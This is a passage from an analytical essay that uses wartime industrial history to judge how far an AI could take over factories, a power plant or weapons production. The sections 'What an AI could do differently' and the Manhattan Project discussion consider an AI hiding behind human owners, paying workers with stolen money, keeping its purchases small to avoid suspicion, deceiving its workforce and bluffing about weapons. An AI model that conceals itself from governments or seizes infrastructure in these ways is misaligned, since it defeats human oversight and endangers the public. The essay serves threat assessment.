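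The plant kept operating after Russian forces captured it. The fighting set fire to a training building but did not damage the reactors, one of which was generating at the time. According to the timeline in World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine*, Ukrainian staff then kept two or three reactors running through much of the spring and summer under Russian command. Managers needed the commander's approval for every action, including technical ones. By late April, Russia had sent only about ten people from its nuclear company, Rosatom. In October Russian forces detained the plant's director, who did not return to the job.

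The station stopped generating mainly because its power lines were damaged. A nuclear station needs power lines to carry its output away and to bring in power for cooling when its reactors are off. In August and September 2022, shelling repeatedly cut the station's connections, until one reactor was running at low power just to supply the site. By the middle of September, all six reactors had stopped generating.

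Ten grid lines served the station before the war, and only one still worked in September 2026. Rostampour reports 25 complete losses of outside power by mid-August, 13 of them in the previous four months. In *Repeated blackouts at the ZNPP accelerate equipment degradation and increase safety risks* (2026), the Ukrainian operator Energoatom counts 26. Each time, the station has had to run on diesel generators, and Energoatom warns that these frequent short runs are wearing them out. Shelling and the difficulty of repairing lines in a war zone are enough to explain many of the failures, though Energoatom, which wants the plant back, blames the occupiers' incompetence. In the autumn of 2025 the station had no outside power for a month, until a local ceasefire allowed crews to mend a line.

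Even with new lines, the station would be short of water. In June 2023 the Kakhovka dam downstream broke, draining the reservoir that cooled the station. Workers have since drilled wells that supply almost all the water the six idle reactors need. But a running reactor gives off hundreds of times more heat than one that has been off for years, so restarting several of them would require much more water.

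Safety rules and politics became factors later. In June 2023, Ukraine's regulator ordered all six reactors into cold shutdown, though they had already stopped generating electricity. But the occupiers kept one or two of them hot until April 2024, partly to heat the nearby town of Enerhodar. The United States and Russia have each proposed an arrangement for running the plant, and Ukraine opposes both. A restart would therefore need power lines, cooling water, and either a political settlement or a willingness to go ahead without one.

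It would also need qualified people, although a lack of them did not cause the original shutdown. Russia's brief occupation of the closed Chernobyl plant shows how hard such staff can be to replace. The people on duty when the troops arrived in February 2022 worked for nearly four weeks before about half of them could go home. At Zaporizhzhia the staff largely did what the occupiers wanted, but Russia still ended up with no electricity.

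Zaporizhzhia is an extreme case because it is close to the front line. An AI that quietly gained control of a power station in peacetime could expect intact power lines and a full reservoir. It would face Russia's problems only if somebody fought for the station.

### How Nexperia came apart

The Chinese company Wingtech has owned Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, since 2019. Nexperia makes cheap, basic chips for things like airbags and central locking, and a car may contain hundreds of them. It makes silicon wafers, the thin discs that carry many chips, in Hamburg and Manchester. It used to send most of the wafers to China, where workers cut them up, then packaged and tested the chips. A single plant in Dongguan handled about 70% of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

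In 2025 the Dutch government came to believe that Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving technology, money and production capacity abroad. Wingtech rejects the accusations. On 30 September the Minister of Economic Affairs issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law the government had not used since 1952.

The order was narrower than the seizure many news reports described. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that the minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia, its future as a Dutch and European business, or a supply chain important to Europe. Normal production could continue, and the state did not become the owner. The ministry told the BBC (*Battle over Chinese chip maker rocks global car industry*) that the measure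 could last up to a year, was not a takeover and gave the government no legal control of the company. The minister suspended it on 19 November 2025.

A court took control away from Wingtech in a separate case brought by other members of Nexperia's board. *Europe's chip crisis* (2026), by the international law firm CMS, describes how they went to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal the day after the minister's order. The court suspended Zhang the same day, appointed an independent director and placed Wingtech's shares under outside management. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) adds that this director had the decisive vote and that all but one of the shares were transferred. The court's measures continued after the minister suspended the order, and in February 2026 the court extended them during an investigation it ordered into Nexperia.

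So by October 2025 people in the Netherlands had legal authority over the whole company, including the plant in Dongguan, but they soon found that they could not exercise it there. China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Wingtech reportedly wrote to employees there, telling them to follow only Chinese management and ignore orders from the Netherlands (Techzine, *Nexperia live blog*). The Chinese business began selling only within China and only in yuan. On 26 October the Dutch headquarters stopped sending it wafers, saying that local managers had not kept to the agreed payment terms. Dongguan's packaging lines were now running low on wafers, while Europe had too few places to package the wafers it had.

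Carmakers felt the effects within weeks. Honda cut production at a plant in Canada, according to Calatayud and Kirby's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*. That headline later needed a correction because the Dutch had only suspended the order. *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* (SOAS China Institute, 2025) reports that production lines in Germany and central Europe slowed or paused. Some carmakers had enough chips for only a few days. Other firms make similar chips, but a carmaker normally needs months to test and approve a substitute. China began granting exemptions from its ban in November, but Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, dates the carmakers' workaround to January 2026.

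The two halves of Nexperia have operated separately ever since. The European half had wafers but needed packaging, so it expanded its plants in Malaysia and the Philippines. Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) reports that by October 2026 it had installed capacity for about 55 billion units a year. It also arranged for the Indian company Tata Electronics to make wafers and package chips, and formed a partnership with the American company Polar Semiconductor. Its third-quarter revenue was $389 million, about three-quarters of Nexperia's quarterly average in 2024, when the company still included the Chinese business. Some customers now prefer a supplier that does not depend on China. But the European half cannot meet demand, according to CFi.CN's *Nexperia CEO称与中国业务复合仍有希望* (2026), a Chinese summary of remarks by its interim chief executive.

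The Chinese half, by contrast, could package chips but needed wafers, so it turned to Chinese manufacturers. It had made small batches of chips from larger, 12-inch wafers by March 2026, and began early production with them in July and August. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) reports that in late August, 330 days after the disruption began, it announced complete Chinese supply chains for two types of chip. It had also lost access to the headquarters' computer systems and data, but had its own system by May. China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026) relays the Chinese half's claim that it delivered over 40 billion chips in eleven months with no quality problems.

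China Daily is a state newspaper, and the company was speaking at a product launch, so the claim should be read with some caution. In November 2025 the Dutch headquarters had warned customers that chips leaving China after 13 October might not be genuine or meet its standards, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. The recovery was also slower than the Chinese business had suggested. The business told customers in December 2025 that it had enough wafers for all of 2026, but in September its head told Yicai that the Dongguan plant was still only "gradually" recovering.

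Nexperia remains split. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports the losses from the split. In November 2026 the two sides were still fighting in Dutch and Chinese courts, although the interim chief executive told Reuters that they might reunite.

The recovery fits the conclusion of the economist Mançur Olson, who studied why blockades and bombing had so often failed to bring down enemy economies in the Second World War. In another chapter of the collection on the economics of that war, Mark Harrison summarises Olson's conclusion that no particular good is essential, because people can usually find another way to serve the same purpose. Both halves of Nexperia found another way, but the European half had existing plants to expand, and the Chinese half could draw on the chip industry of a very large country. Even with these advantages,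 and though the chips were simple, each half needed most of a year.

### What an AI could do differently

An AI that took over a factory would inherit its dependence on staff and suppliers. From a distance, it could stop production much more easily than it could keep the factory running. If it hacked Nexperia's headquarters and gained full command of the company's computers, it would be roughly where the Dutch directors were in October 2025. It could cut off logins, data and deliveries, but it couldn't make anyone in Dongguan package a chip.

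Plants where software already operates the machines would be easier to take over, because an AI could run them without the operators' consent, which neither Germany nor Russia could do. It would need fewer people in the control room, but someone would still have to replace worn parts and unload deliveries. At Zaporizhzhia the most urgent jobs have been repairing power lines, drilling wells and maintaining diesel generators, all of which require people or machines on site. Robots may eventually do such work, but until they can, an AI has to keep repair crews willing to come.

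Paying the factories is the obvious method, and the evidence from German-occupied western Europe favours it. German orders backed by payment produced a boom, while the hunt for workers drove people into hiding. An AI might pay with money that it had earned or stolen, and most employees would not ask where their wages came from. It might also avoid some German mistakes. Generals, party leaders and occupation officials all followed their own policies, whereas a single AI, or several that cooperated, could plan more consistently. It could see that a French factory was worth little without coal, but planning would not increase the coal supply, so it would still have to take the coal from another user.

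Money has a weakness as well, since governments can block it. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). An AI in open conflict with a state would have to expect the same for every account the state could identify.

This makes concealment the most important difference. People in occupied Europe knew who the occupiers were, as people at Zaporizhzhia do now. An AI that hid behind human owners, as Karnofsky imagines, would keep its workers and suppliers, and nobody would bomb its power lines. Wingtech did not hide its ownership of Nexperia, but even so, the factories and their supply chain worked together for about six years under an owner whom many Western officials distrusted. The chain broke only after directors and officials decided that the man in charge was working against the company.

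An oversized order was part of what made them suspicious. According to court documents described by Techzine, Zhang had pushed Nexperia to order $200 million worth of wafers from another company he had founded, when it needed only $70 million to $80 million worth. A hidden AI would have the same problem. It could probably buy or divert modest quantities of what a factory already made. Taking 2% of the output of a plant that made a million electric motors a year would give it 20,000 motors. But a car factory that suddenly began to make weapons would need new tools, new materials and new instructions for thousands of people, some of whom would wonder why. It would be harder for an AI to stay hidden if it needed more goods or needed them sooner.

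Once the AI was discovered, its opponents could stop production without attacking the factory itself. During the Second World War, Mitsubishi raised aircraft production at its Nagoya works by buying parts from a growing network of suppliers. Tetsuji Okazaki, writing in Broadberry and Harrison's collection, shows that production collapsed when bombing and an earthquake destroyed that network. An AI that had taken over an assembly plant could lose its output in the same way, or because suppliers stopped sending parts once they learned who the customer was.

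It could then look for new suppliers, as both halves of Nexperia did. Those companies had support from courts and governments, customers who wanted them to succeed, and time to wait. An exposed AI without a state's support would be looking for suppliers while governments closed its accounts and warned those suppliers about it.

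## The Manhattan Project: a few weapons from inefficient plants

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had almost everything an exposed AI would lack. A government funded it, suppliers gave it priority, and no enemy could reach its factories. The project is also the strongest historical case for brute-force production. When President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December 1942, scientists had made only laboratory samples of the materials a bomb needs. The United States bombed Hiroshima 31 months later, with uranium from plants that were making about a third of a kilogram a day.

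### Several unproven methods at once

The Hiroshima bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. Separating it, known as enrichment, was so difficult that in May 1942 a committee of scientists could not tell which of the proposed methods would work. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, the committee recommended pursuing all of them. These were three ways of enriching uranium, plus the production of plutonium, an alternative bomb material made in nuclear reactors.

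Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took command in September, told scientists that a wrong decision was better than none and that time was worth more than money. By the end of the year the project had dropped one enrichment method, the centrifuge, and was taking the other two straight to full-scale plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Groves's contractors skipped the small trial plants that manufacturers normally build to find faults cheaply, so they found the faults in the full-scale plants.

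In July 1943 the bomb designers at Los Alamos, New Mexico, warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as they had estimated. Groves agreed to double the size of Y-12, the electromagnetic enrichment plant, before any of it had run. The first section started that autumn and broke down so badly that in December he shut it and sent its magnet coils back to the manufacturer. The second section, which started in January, worked little better. By the end of February 1944 it had made about 200 grams of partly enriched uranium.

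K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, was the most expensive plant in the project. At the start of 1944, nobody could make one of its key components well enough. According to Gosling, the only option left was to make so many that the small share meeting the specification would be enough.

By the middle of 1944 neither plant looked able to produce enough by itself, so Groves combined them. He also added a third method, thermal diffusion, which the project's scientific leaders had passed over but the navy had kept developing. He gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant about 20 times the size of the navy's. It was producing small amounts that winter but was not complete until March 1945. Uranium then went from the thermal plant to K-25 and finally to Y-12, and each plant raised the concentration further, as the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium* explains. The thermal plant could never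 have made bomb material itself, but it reduced the work left for K-25.

In August 1944 Groves promised the army's chief of staff a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945. The United States dropped it on 6 August, after several days of bad weather. In September Groves shut down the most wasteful facilities, closing the thermal plant and idling the first stage of Y-12, because an improved K-25 could now do their work.

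### Money, workers, electricity and silver

The project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). About 80% of this went to producing uranium and plutonium, and only 4% to the Los Alamos laboratory. Nearly three-quarters of the total was spent on building plants rather than running them. The project spent about $27 million on heavy water, a backup reactor material that it never needed on a large scale.

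The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, but turnover was high. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, a fifth of the construction workforce left in an average month. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, accounts for this turnover and estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb during the war, or one in 250 Americans.

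The physicist Cameron Reed checked the records and found that Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of all the power generated in the United States. Writers often exaggerate this share, and Gosling repeats a claim that it was one-seventh. In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, Reed suspects that the army engineer who first made that claim was thinking of the regional power supplier's output. Even so, the plants used an enormous amount of energy for one bomb. By the end of July 1945, Y-12 alone had used about 100 times as much as the Hiroshima explosion released.

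The magnets at Y-12 needed thousands of tons of copper, which was scarce in wartime. Silver also conducts electricity well, so the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of it from the US Treasury. The silver was one of the project's cheaper inputs because the magnets did not use it up. Officials returned the last bars in 1970, and Inside Science's *Silver Crucial For WWII Bomb* (2010) reports that only about 0.04% was missing, which would be around six tons.

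The Manhattan Project cost less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war. According to *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, by Brookings, the country spent about three times as much on tanks as on the bomb.

### Two months for another uranium bomb

For decades the government kept the output of these plants even more secret than the rest of the project. Wellerstein (2025) reconstructed it from declassified records in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and Oak Ridge had shipped that much to Los Alamos only by around 17 July 1945, three weeks before the attack. By 12 August the total was about 81 kilograms, so the United States had roughly a quarter of the uranium for a second bomb of the same type.

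Wellerstein estimates that the second would not have been ready until mid-September, and that such bombs would have come about two months apart. This looks slightly optimistic, because two bombs needed 128 kilograms and the inventory shows 104 by 9 September. At that autumn's average rate, the plants would have produced the remaining 24 kilograms around the end of the month.

In October 1944, Oak Ridge was shipping little more than 50 grams of enriched uranium a day. At that rate, producing enough for one bomb would have taken over three years. In 1946, after the war had ended, it averaged 2.3 kilograms a day, enough for a bomb every four weeks.

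Hanford's plutonium gave the United States a better supply of weapons. By the end of August, Hanford had made enough for about five bombs and was adding enough for about two more each month. These production figures are approximate because Wellerstein had to read them from a barely legible microfilm. The United States had already used two plutonium bombs, in a test in New Mexico on 16 July and on Nagasaki on 9 August. Groves had backed several methods because he did not know which would work, so he was not relying on uranium alone once the United States had used its first uranium bomb.

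With so few bombs, losing one would have been a serious setback. The cruiser Indianapolis carried part of the Hiroshima bomb's uranium to Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers flew. A Japanese submarine sank the ship a few days after it had unloaded. If the submarine had sunk it on the way to Tinian, the United States could not have replaced the uranium for weeks.

The bomb was also inefficient. It exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, while a kilogram of uranium-235 releases as much energy as roughly 17,000 tons if all its atoms split, or fission. So a little under one kilogram of the bomb's 64 kilograms of uranium fissioned, or about 1.4%, and the explosion scattered the rest. The bomb still killed about 70,000 people at once and devastated five square miles of the city.

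After the New Mexico test, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested remaking the uranium into several bombs of the more efficient type. Wellerstein says that Groves refused because he wanted the bomb ready as soon as possible, even if that meant one inefficient weapon in August instead of several better ones later.

### A large economy that nobody was bombing

The project could tolerate such waste because it needed so few bombs. Efficiency would have mattered far more if it had needed many. As a rough illustration, if Groves had needed 100 uranium bombs by August 1945 instead of one, he would have needed 100 times the plant, assuming no savings from scale. Oak Ridge cost $1.19 billion, so 100 times the plant would have cost about $119 billion, or 40% of everything the United States spent on the war.

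No other country built even one bomb during the war. British scientists did much of the early theory, but Britain could not spare the resources for a full project while it was fighting for survival. Japan's research lost priority as materials ran short. German scientists understood a good deal of the physics, but Wellerstein argues that Germany came nowhere near a bomb because it never turned that knowledge into an industrial programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Even with help from spies, it needed about 600,000 people by one estimate.

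The American economy was rich and safe from enemy bombing. Oak Ridge, with three plants that depended on one another, would have been a huge and fragile target for an enemy able to bomb it. An AI that relied on brute-force production would offer its enemies a similar target.

The project's secrecy gives some support to the pessimists' view. Many workers learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio, so a large workforce can produce a weapon without knowing it. But the US government was keeping the secret, and Soviet agents still found out, even though the government could censor letters, buy land and take silver from the Treasury without public explanation. An AI might deceive its workers in the same way, but it would also have to hide half a million of them from the government, unless it already controlled that government.

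The project also did not have to produce a way to deliver the bombs. The air force already had the B-29 heavy bomber and a base within range of Japan. Brookings puts the cost of modifying 46 B-29s, training the crews and supporting them at $76 million in 1996 prices, compared with $20 billion for the bombs. Delivery was cheap only because the country had already paid for the bomber fleet, which Wellerstein estimates cost about $2.5 billion at the time, more than the whole Manhattan Project.

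By then American aircraft were attacking Japanese cities with little opposition. One night of firebombing in March 1945 had killed nearly 100,000 people in Tokyo, and the US Navy had cut Japan's supply lines. The Manhattan Project therefore shows that a few inefficiently made weapons can add to an overwhelming force, but it is much weaker evidence that they can replace one.

### Did the bombs make Japan surrender?

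Japan announced its surrender on 14 August, eight days after the bombing of Hiroshima. But the Soviet Union had declared war on 8 August and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria early the next morning, a few hours before the United States bombed Nagasaki. Historians still disagree about which of these events mattered most.

The historian Sadao Asada argues that Japan would almost certainly not have surrendered that August without the atomic bombs. He bases much of his argument on what Japan's leaders said before the Soviet attack. On 8 August the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, told Emperor Hirohito that the new bomb should be the occasion for ending the war, and the emperor agreed that it should end as soon as possible. That night the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, told an aide that the next day he would give his views on ending the war. Asada adds that the bomb was a greater shock than the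 Soviet attack, because nobody expected it and it struck Japan itself. Richard Frank, an American historian, also considers Hiroshima more decisive than the Soviet attack.

Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, argues instead that neither event forced an immediate surrender, but that the Soviet attack alone might have brought one before November and the bombs alone would not have. Japan had been hoping that the Soviet Union, still neutral, would help it negotiate better terms. The day after Hiroshima, Togo sent an urgent telegram asking Japan's ambassador in Moscow to get an answer. The Supreme War Council, the six men who directed the war, did not meet until 9 August, after the Soviet attack had destroyed that hope. Hasegawa also argues that the number of deaths mattered little to leaders who were ready to sacrifice millions more to preserve the emperor's position.

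More recent evidence slightly favours Hasegawa. Chijiwa (2025), in *Reconsidering the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the United States*, points to the official annals of Hirohito's reign, published in 2014. The annals put Togo's meeting with the emperor at 4:40 in the afternoon, while an earlier record put it in the morning. A telegram had arrived at noon saying the Soviet foreign minister would see the ambassador that night. So when the two men talked about ending the war quickly, they may still have meant to do it through Moscow.

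The emperor's own explanations do not settle the matter, since he had reasons to tell each audience what would best persuade it to stop fighting. According to the Nuclear Museum, his speech to the public mentioned the atomic bomb but not the Soviet invasion, while a later message to the troops mentioned the invasion. The two camps also partly agree. Hasegawa wrote on History News Network that the bomb and the Soviet attack had a cumulative effect, as Asada also believes.

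The threat of more bombs may have mattered as well as the two explosions. American broadcasts warned that more cities would follow, and Togo told the cabinet this on 7 August. Nobody in Tokyo could check how much uranium the United States had left. An AI with two or three weapons might bluff in the same way, but it might not be believed. The army minister, Korechika Anami, dismissed the American announcement as propaganda. The United States did not have to rely on its warning, because it also had a bomber fleet, a blockade and an invasion planned for November.

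## The V-2 and the Me 262: advanced weapons that changed little

Germany also hoped that advanced technology would rescue it. In 1944 it introduced the V-2, the first ballistic missile used in combat, and the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service. Neither did much to delay Germany's defeat. In *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”* (2020), Neufeld, a curator at the Smithsonian's air and space museum, argues that they came too early, rather than too late as is often said, because the technology was still too crude to be worth what Germany spent on it.

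An advanced weapon can fail to matter because its maker has too few, because too many break down or miss, or because each one does too little even when it works. Building more factories makes sense if the only problem is a shortage, but it is a poor way to deal with unreliability. If each weapon does too little, the maker may be better off with a different one.

### What 6,000 rockets achieved

The V-2 fell faster than sound, and the Allies had no way to shoot it down. It carried a tonne of explosive up to about 210 miles. Hitler ordered mass production in July 1943, and planners aimed for 2,000 a month. Much of the evidence on what followed comes from Georg Rickhey, who ran the main factory and whose estimates appear in the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). Rickhey put peak output at about 900 a month, but the armaments ministry recorded no more than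 700 in any month and about 6,000 in total.

The factory became much more efficient with practice. Rickhey estimated that the hundredth rocket took 17,000 hours of labour and the thousandth 7,500, and that the ten-thousandth would have taken 3,500. On those figures, labour per rocket fell by a little over a fifth each time total output doubled.

Making the rockets work was harder. Early in 1944, about 80% of the rockets Germany fired burst in the air before reaching their targets. Engineers needed three months to correct the fault, and in June Hitler cut production to 156 a month until they had done so. Rickhey thought experiments used up about 3,000 rockets, half of all that Germany built. Germany fired roughly another 3,000 at the enemy, mostly at London and the Belgian port of Antwerp.

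Germany aimed 1,359 V-2s at London. According to *The Long-Range Rocket Offensive*, an appendix to a British official history, about a fifth never reached Britain or the sea just off its coast. Only 517, or 38%, came down in the London region. British intelligence made the aim worse by sending false reports of where the rockets were landing, through agents Germany believed were its own.

The V-2 attacks killed about 2,700 people in the London area, or about two for each of the 1,359 rockets aimed at it. If every rocket had landed in the London region and been as deadly as the 517 that reached it, they would have killed about 7,100. If Germany had fired ten times as many with the same poor aim, they would have killed about 27,000. Even that is less than a third of the toll from the one night of firebombing in Tokyo.

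All the V-2s that Germany fired in combat carried about 3,000 tonnes of explosive, roughly a thousandth of the 2.7 million tons of bombs that British and American aircraft dropped in the European war. Unlike a bomber, each V-2 could also be used only once. The US Strategic Bombing Survey suggested that the outcome for London might have been considerably different if the attacks had begun a year earlier with ten times as many rockets. That would have been much worse for Londoners, but it would still have amounted to only about 1% of the Allied tonnage, and the German bombing of British cities earlier in the war had stiffened resistance.

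So the best explanation for the V-2's failure is that each rocket did too little damage. Poor reliability and accuracy made this worse, but even if Germany had corrected both, the V-2 would still have been an extremely expensive way to deliver a tonne of explosive to a random part of a large city. An atomic warhead would have made the same rocket far more destructive.

### What the V-2 cost

Prisoners built most of the V-2s. After British bombers attacked the rocket research centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, Hitler ordered production underground, and the SS sent concentration camp prisoners to extend the tunnels of an old mine near Nordhausen. In *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor*, Neufeld (2020) describes how the prisoners slept beside the blasting in dusty tunnels, with little food and half-barrels for toilets. By the end of that winter 3,000 had died, and the SS had shipped another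 3,000 who were ill or dying to other camps, where they faced certain death.

Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 deaths in this factory and its camp to the V-2 programme, about twice the number of people the rocket killed on the Allied side (a little over 5,000). Nobody has counted the deaths at the programme's other sites, which Neufeld thinks could add up to another 10,000.

This brutality also damaged production. So many prisoners died that the factory struggled to maintain its standards. Some prisoners let dust into the delicate steering controls, which was easy to do, and inspectors rejected many of these parts. The SS hanged prisoners it accused of sabotage. It treated prisoners at the main camp slightly better in 1944, partly because managers needed better work from them.

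Germany had an alternative that took less labour, the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that carried about the same weight of explosive. Each V-1 took about 800 hours to build, so the work that went into the thousandth V-2 could have made nine of them. British fighters, guns and balloons destroyed rather more than half of the V-1s that approached England. Even so, the labour for one V-2 might have sent about four V-1s past these defences, before allowing for the many that failed at launch. The V-1 also forced the Allies to spend more on defence than the V-2 did, because they could stop it. The V-2's real advantage was its range, which let it reach London from the Netherlands after Allied armies had overrun the V-1's launch sites on the French coast.

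The history website Weapons and Warfare cites an American estimate that V-1 and V-2 production in 1944 and 1945 cost Germany as much as 24,000 fighter aircraft. This figure is a good measure of the expense, but Germany could not simply have built the fighters instead. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that neither weapon took a large share of its resources directly from the aircraft industry, although Hitler's insistence on them sometimes disrupted the industry's supplies of material and labour. Germany was also struggling to use the aircraft it already had.

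### Why so few Me 262s fought

The Me 262 was faster than any Allied propeller-driven fighter. Germany completed about 1,400, but by the usual estimate only around 300 saw combat. Former German generals later blamed Hitler for delaying advanced weapons, and Messerschmitt's managers blamed the air ministry. The managers may have been right about the airframe, but the engine, the Jumo 004, was not ready for mass production until June 1944, and large deliveries to Messerschmitt began only in October.

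After that, Germany made plenty of engines. The US Strategic Bombing Survey put the total at about 6,000, with half going to Messerschmitt. That half was enough for 1,500 twin-engined fighters with no spares. Key.Aero's *Wartime German jet engines were made on a vast scale* gives more than 6,500 German jet engines of all types, nine times as many as Britain built.

Germany achieved this quantity by accepting a poor engine. Steel that stays strong in the heat of a jet engine requires metals such as nickel, chromium and molybdenum. Germany began the war with modest stocks of these and lost many of its foreign sources towards the end, so its engineers designed jet engines to use as little scarce metal as possible and to suit mass production. The Jumo 004 needed an overhaul after about 25 hours of flying, while Britain's Welland engine could run for 150. Neufeld gives the German engine only a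 few hours before it was liable to fail catastrophically. About a third of the engines never entered service.

An air force with 300 twin-engined jets, each flying 20 hours a month, would need 480 engine overhauls a month if its engines lasted 25 hours, but only 80 if they lasted 150. A factory that doubled its output of the 25-hour engine would also double the work for mechanics, who would need more spare parts just as the railways that carried them were breaking down.

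The jets that did fly were vulnerable when landing, and the Allies had enough aircraft to wait for them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS’ Eye on Europe* reports that the US Army Air Forces bought 230,175 aircraft during the war. Of these, 34,625 were heavy bombers, about 25 for every Me 262 that Germany built. Britain, the Soviet Union and the US Navy had their own aircraft.

The Me 262 therefore had little effect mainly because it was unreliable. Germany had too few, largely because it could not keep the ones it built flying. A working Me 262 with a good pilot was a dangerous opponent, so the effect per unit was not the problem.

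### Losing aircraft before the battle

The rest of the German air force was weak for reasons other than bad engines. Germany's air force received 39,807 aircraft in 1944, far more than the 22,440 that Allied intelligence had predicted. Phillips O'Brien, a historian of strategy who contributed to Broadberry and Harrison's collection, argues that Allied air and sea power destroyed huge quantities of German and Japanese equipment before it could be used in combat. Land battles, even famous ones such as Kursk, destroyed little by comparison.

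In O'Brien's account, the losses began before production, when attacks on ships and railways kept raw materials from the factories. Bombing then damaged the factories themselves. Germany reported building 53,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that it might have built 18,000 more, or about a third, without the bombing. Roughly half of this loss came from wrecked plants, and the other half from moving production to scattered, less efficient sites.

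Finished aircraft still had to reach the front. Germany and Japan were running out of fuel, so they cut pilot training. Inexperienced pilots then had to fly new aircraft, some with undetected faults, to bases that were short of parts. O'Brien finds that both countries were losing as many aircraft on the way to the front as in combat, and that Japan at times lost twice as many aircraft outside combat as in it.

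The American investigators thought faulty aircraft were a minor part of the problem. They found that German inspectors had generally kept up their standards, and that the Allies' greatest advantage was the skill of their fighter pilots. Fuel was therefore especially important, because pilots need it to train as well as to fight. Germany lost access to Romania's oilfields in August 1944, and repeated bombing of its synthetic fuel plants that summer pushed supply permanently below consumption. By December, Germany's plan for an offensive in the Ardennes relied on capturing Allied fuel.

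O'Brien's argument is partly about which ally deserves credit for defeating Germany, since most German soldiers died fighting the Soviet army. The answer matters little for production, because either way an air force could receive nearly 40,000 aircraft in a year and still be too weak to protect the factories that made them.

The V-2 largely escaped these losses. It needed no pilot, its launchers were mobile and hard to find, and its main factory was under a mountain. Bombing reduced V-1 and V-2 production by only about 20%, mainly by causing shortages of sheet metal and making parts harder to move. Germany launched thousands of V-2s, which is further evidence that the rocket's main weakness was how little damage each one did.

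### The small suppliers of Nagoya

Japan's aircraft industry grew even faster than Germany's, from 306 airframes a month in January 1939 to 2,541 in May 1944. Mitsubishi's Nagoya Aircraft Works was one of the largest producers, and it relied heavily on other firms. Okazaki found that its No. 5 Works, which made army airframes, had four outside parts suppliers in 1937 and 204 in 1944. Large firms mostly provided specialised parts, such as bearings and electrical equipment, while small and medium-sized firms provided ordinary machinery parts.

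For most of the war, the supply of specialised parts limited aircraft production, while the works had enough ordinary parts. But the collapse after the bombing and earthquake of December 1944 came from a sharp fall in deliveries of ordinary parts from the small firms around the city. Okazaki found that only the supply of specialised parts had a clear effect on output between April 1939 and May 1942, whereas only the supply of ordinary parts did between June 1942 and July 1945, a period that includes the collapse.

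Germany had coped much better with a similar blow. In August and October 1943, American bombers hit Schweinfurt, the centre of Germany's ball-bearing industry. Officials confiscated all the bearings they could find and shared them out, and designers cut the number used in airframes by up to 80%. Production was almost back to normal within three months, and the aircraft industry never ran critically short. But Germany had large stocks, other bearing plants and time to adapt, whereas Nagoya's small suppliers were close together and suffered two disasters in the same month.

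Scattering factories protected German production only while the railways worked. When transport failed, assembly plants could not get engines and parts from the scattered sites, and production stopped. The Allies also missed a weak point in V-2 production, a single factory at Jenbach, in Austria, that made the pumps for all the rockets using precision machines and skills that were hard to find elsewhere.

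### Would a better planner have won?

A pessimist can reply that the V-2 was a foolish choice and that an AI would have chosen better. The history gives this reply considerable support. The army's rocket enthusiasts believed that a startling new weapon would break the enemy's morale, and Hitler wanted revenge for the bombing of German cities. The army developed the V-2 while the air force developed the V-1, and their rivalry caused confusion and delay until January 1945. Rickhey told the Americans that when Hitler ordered mass production, the V-2 was too inaccurate to justify its cost, but that this view was overruled. Rickhey had a reason to say so after the war, but judging by the sums, that view was probably right.

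It is harder to say what Germany should have built instead. More V-1s would have needed more sheet steel, which Hitler could have provided, and more launching sites, which the Allies bombed and later captured. More fighters would have needed fuel and pilots. Neufeld thinks Germany could hardly have built the enormous plants needed for an atomic bomb under constant Allied bombing. The Jumo 004 was less of a blunder than the V-2, because its designers were short of metals and time, and a cleverer planner with the same shortages would have faced the same compromise.

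Neufeld thinks Germany had already lost by the end of 1941, when it was at war with the Soviet Union, the United States and the British Commonwealth at once. If so, its most important mistake was going to war with all three, and no choice of weapon in 1943 could have made up for it. This supports the pessimist's case more than any argument about rockets does, since an AI might avoid Germany's mistake by waiting until it had a better chance of winning. But it also means that an AI forced to fight early, perhaps because people had discovered its plans, could not count on an advanced weapon to save it.

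An AI would avoid at least one of Germany's shortages, the lack of trained pilots. Training each new pilot took Germany months and scarce fuel. Once an AI had software that could fly a fighter well, it could copy that software into every aircraft, though it would still need fuel to fly them.

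## Drones and shells in Ukraine: simple weapons made in large numbers

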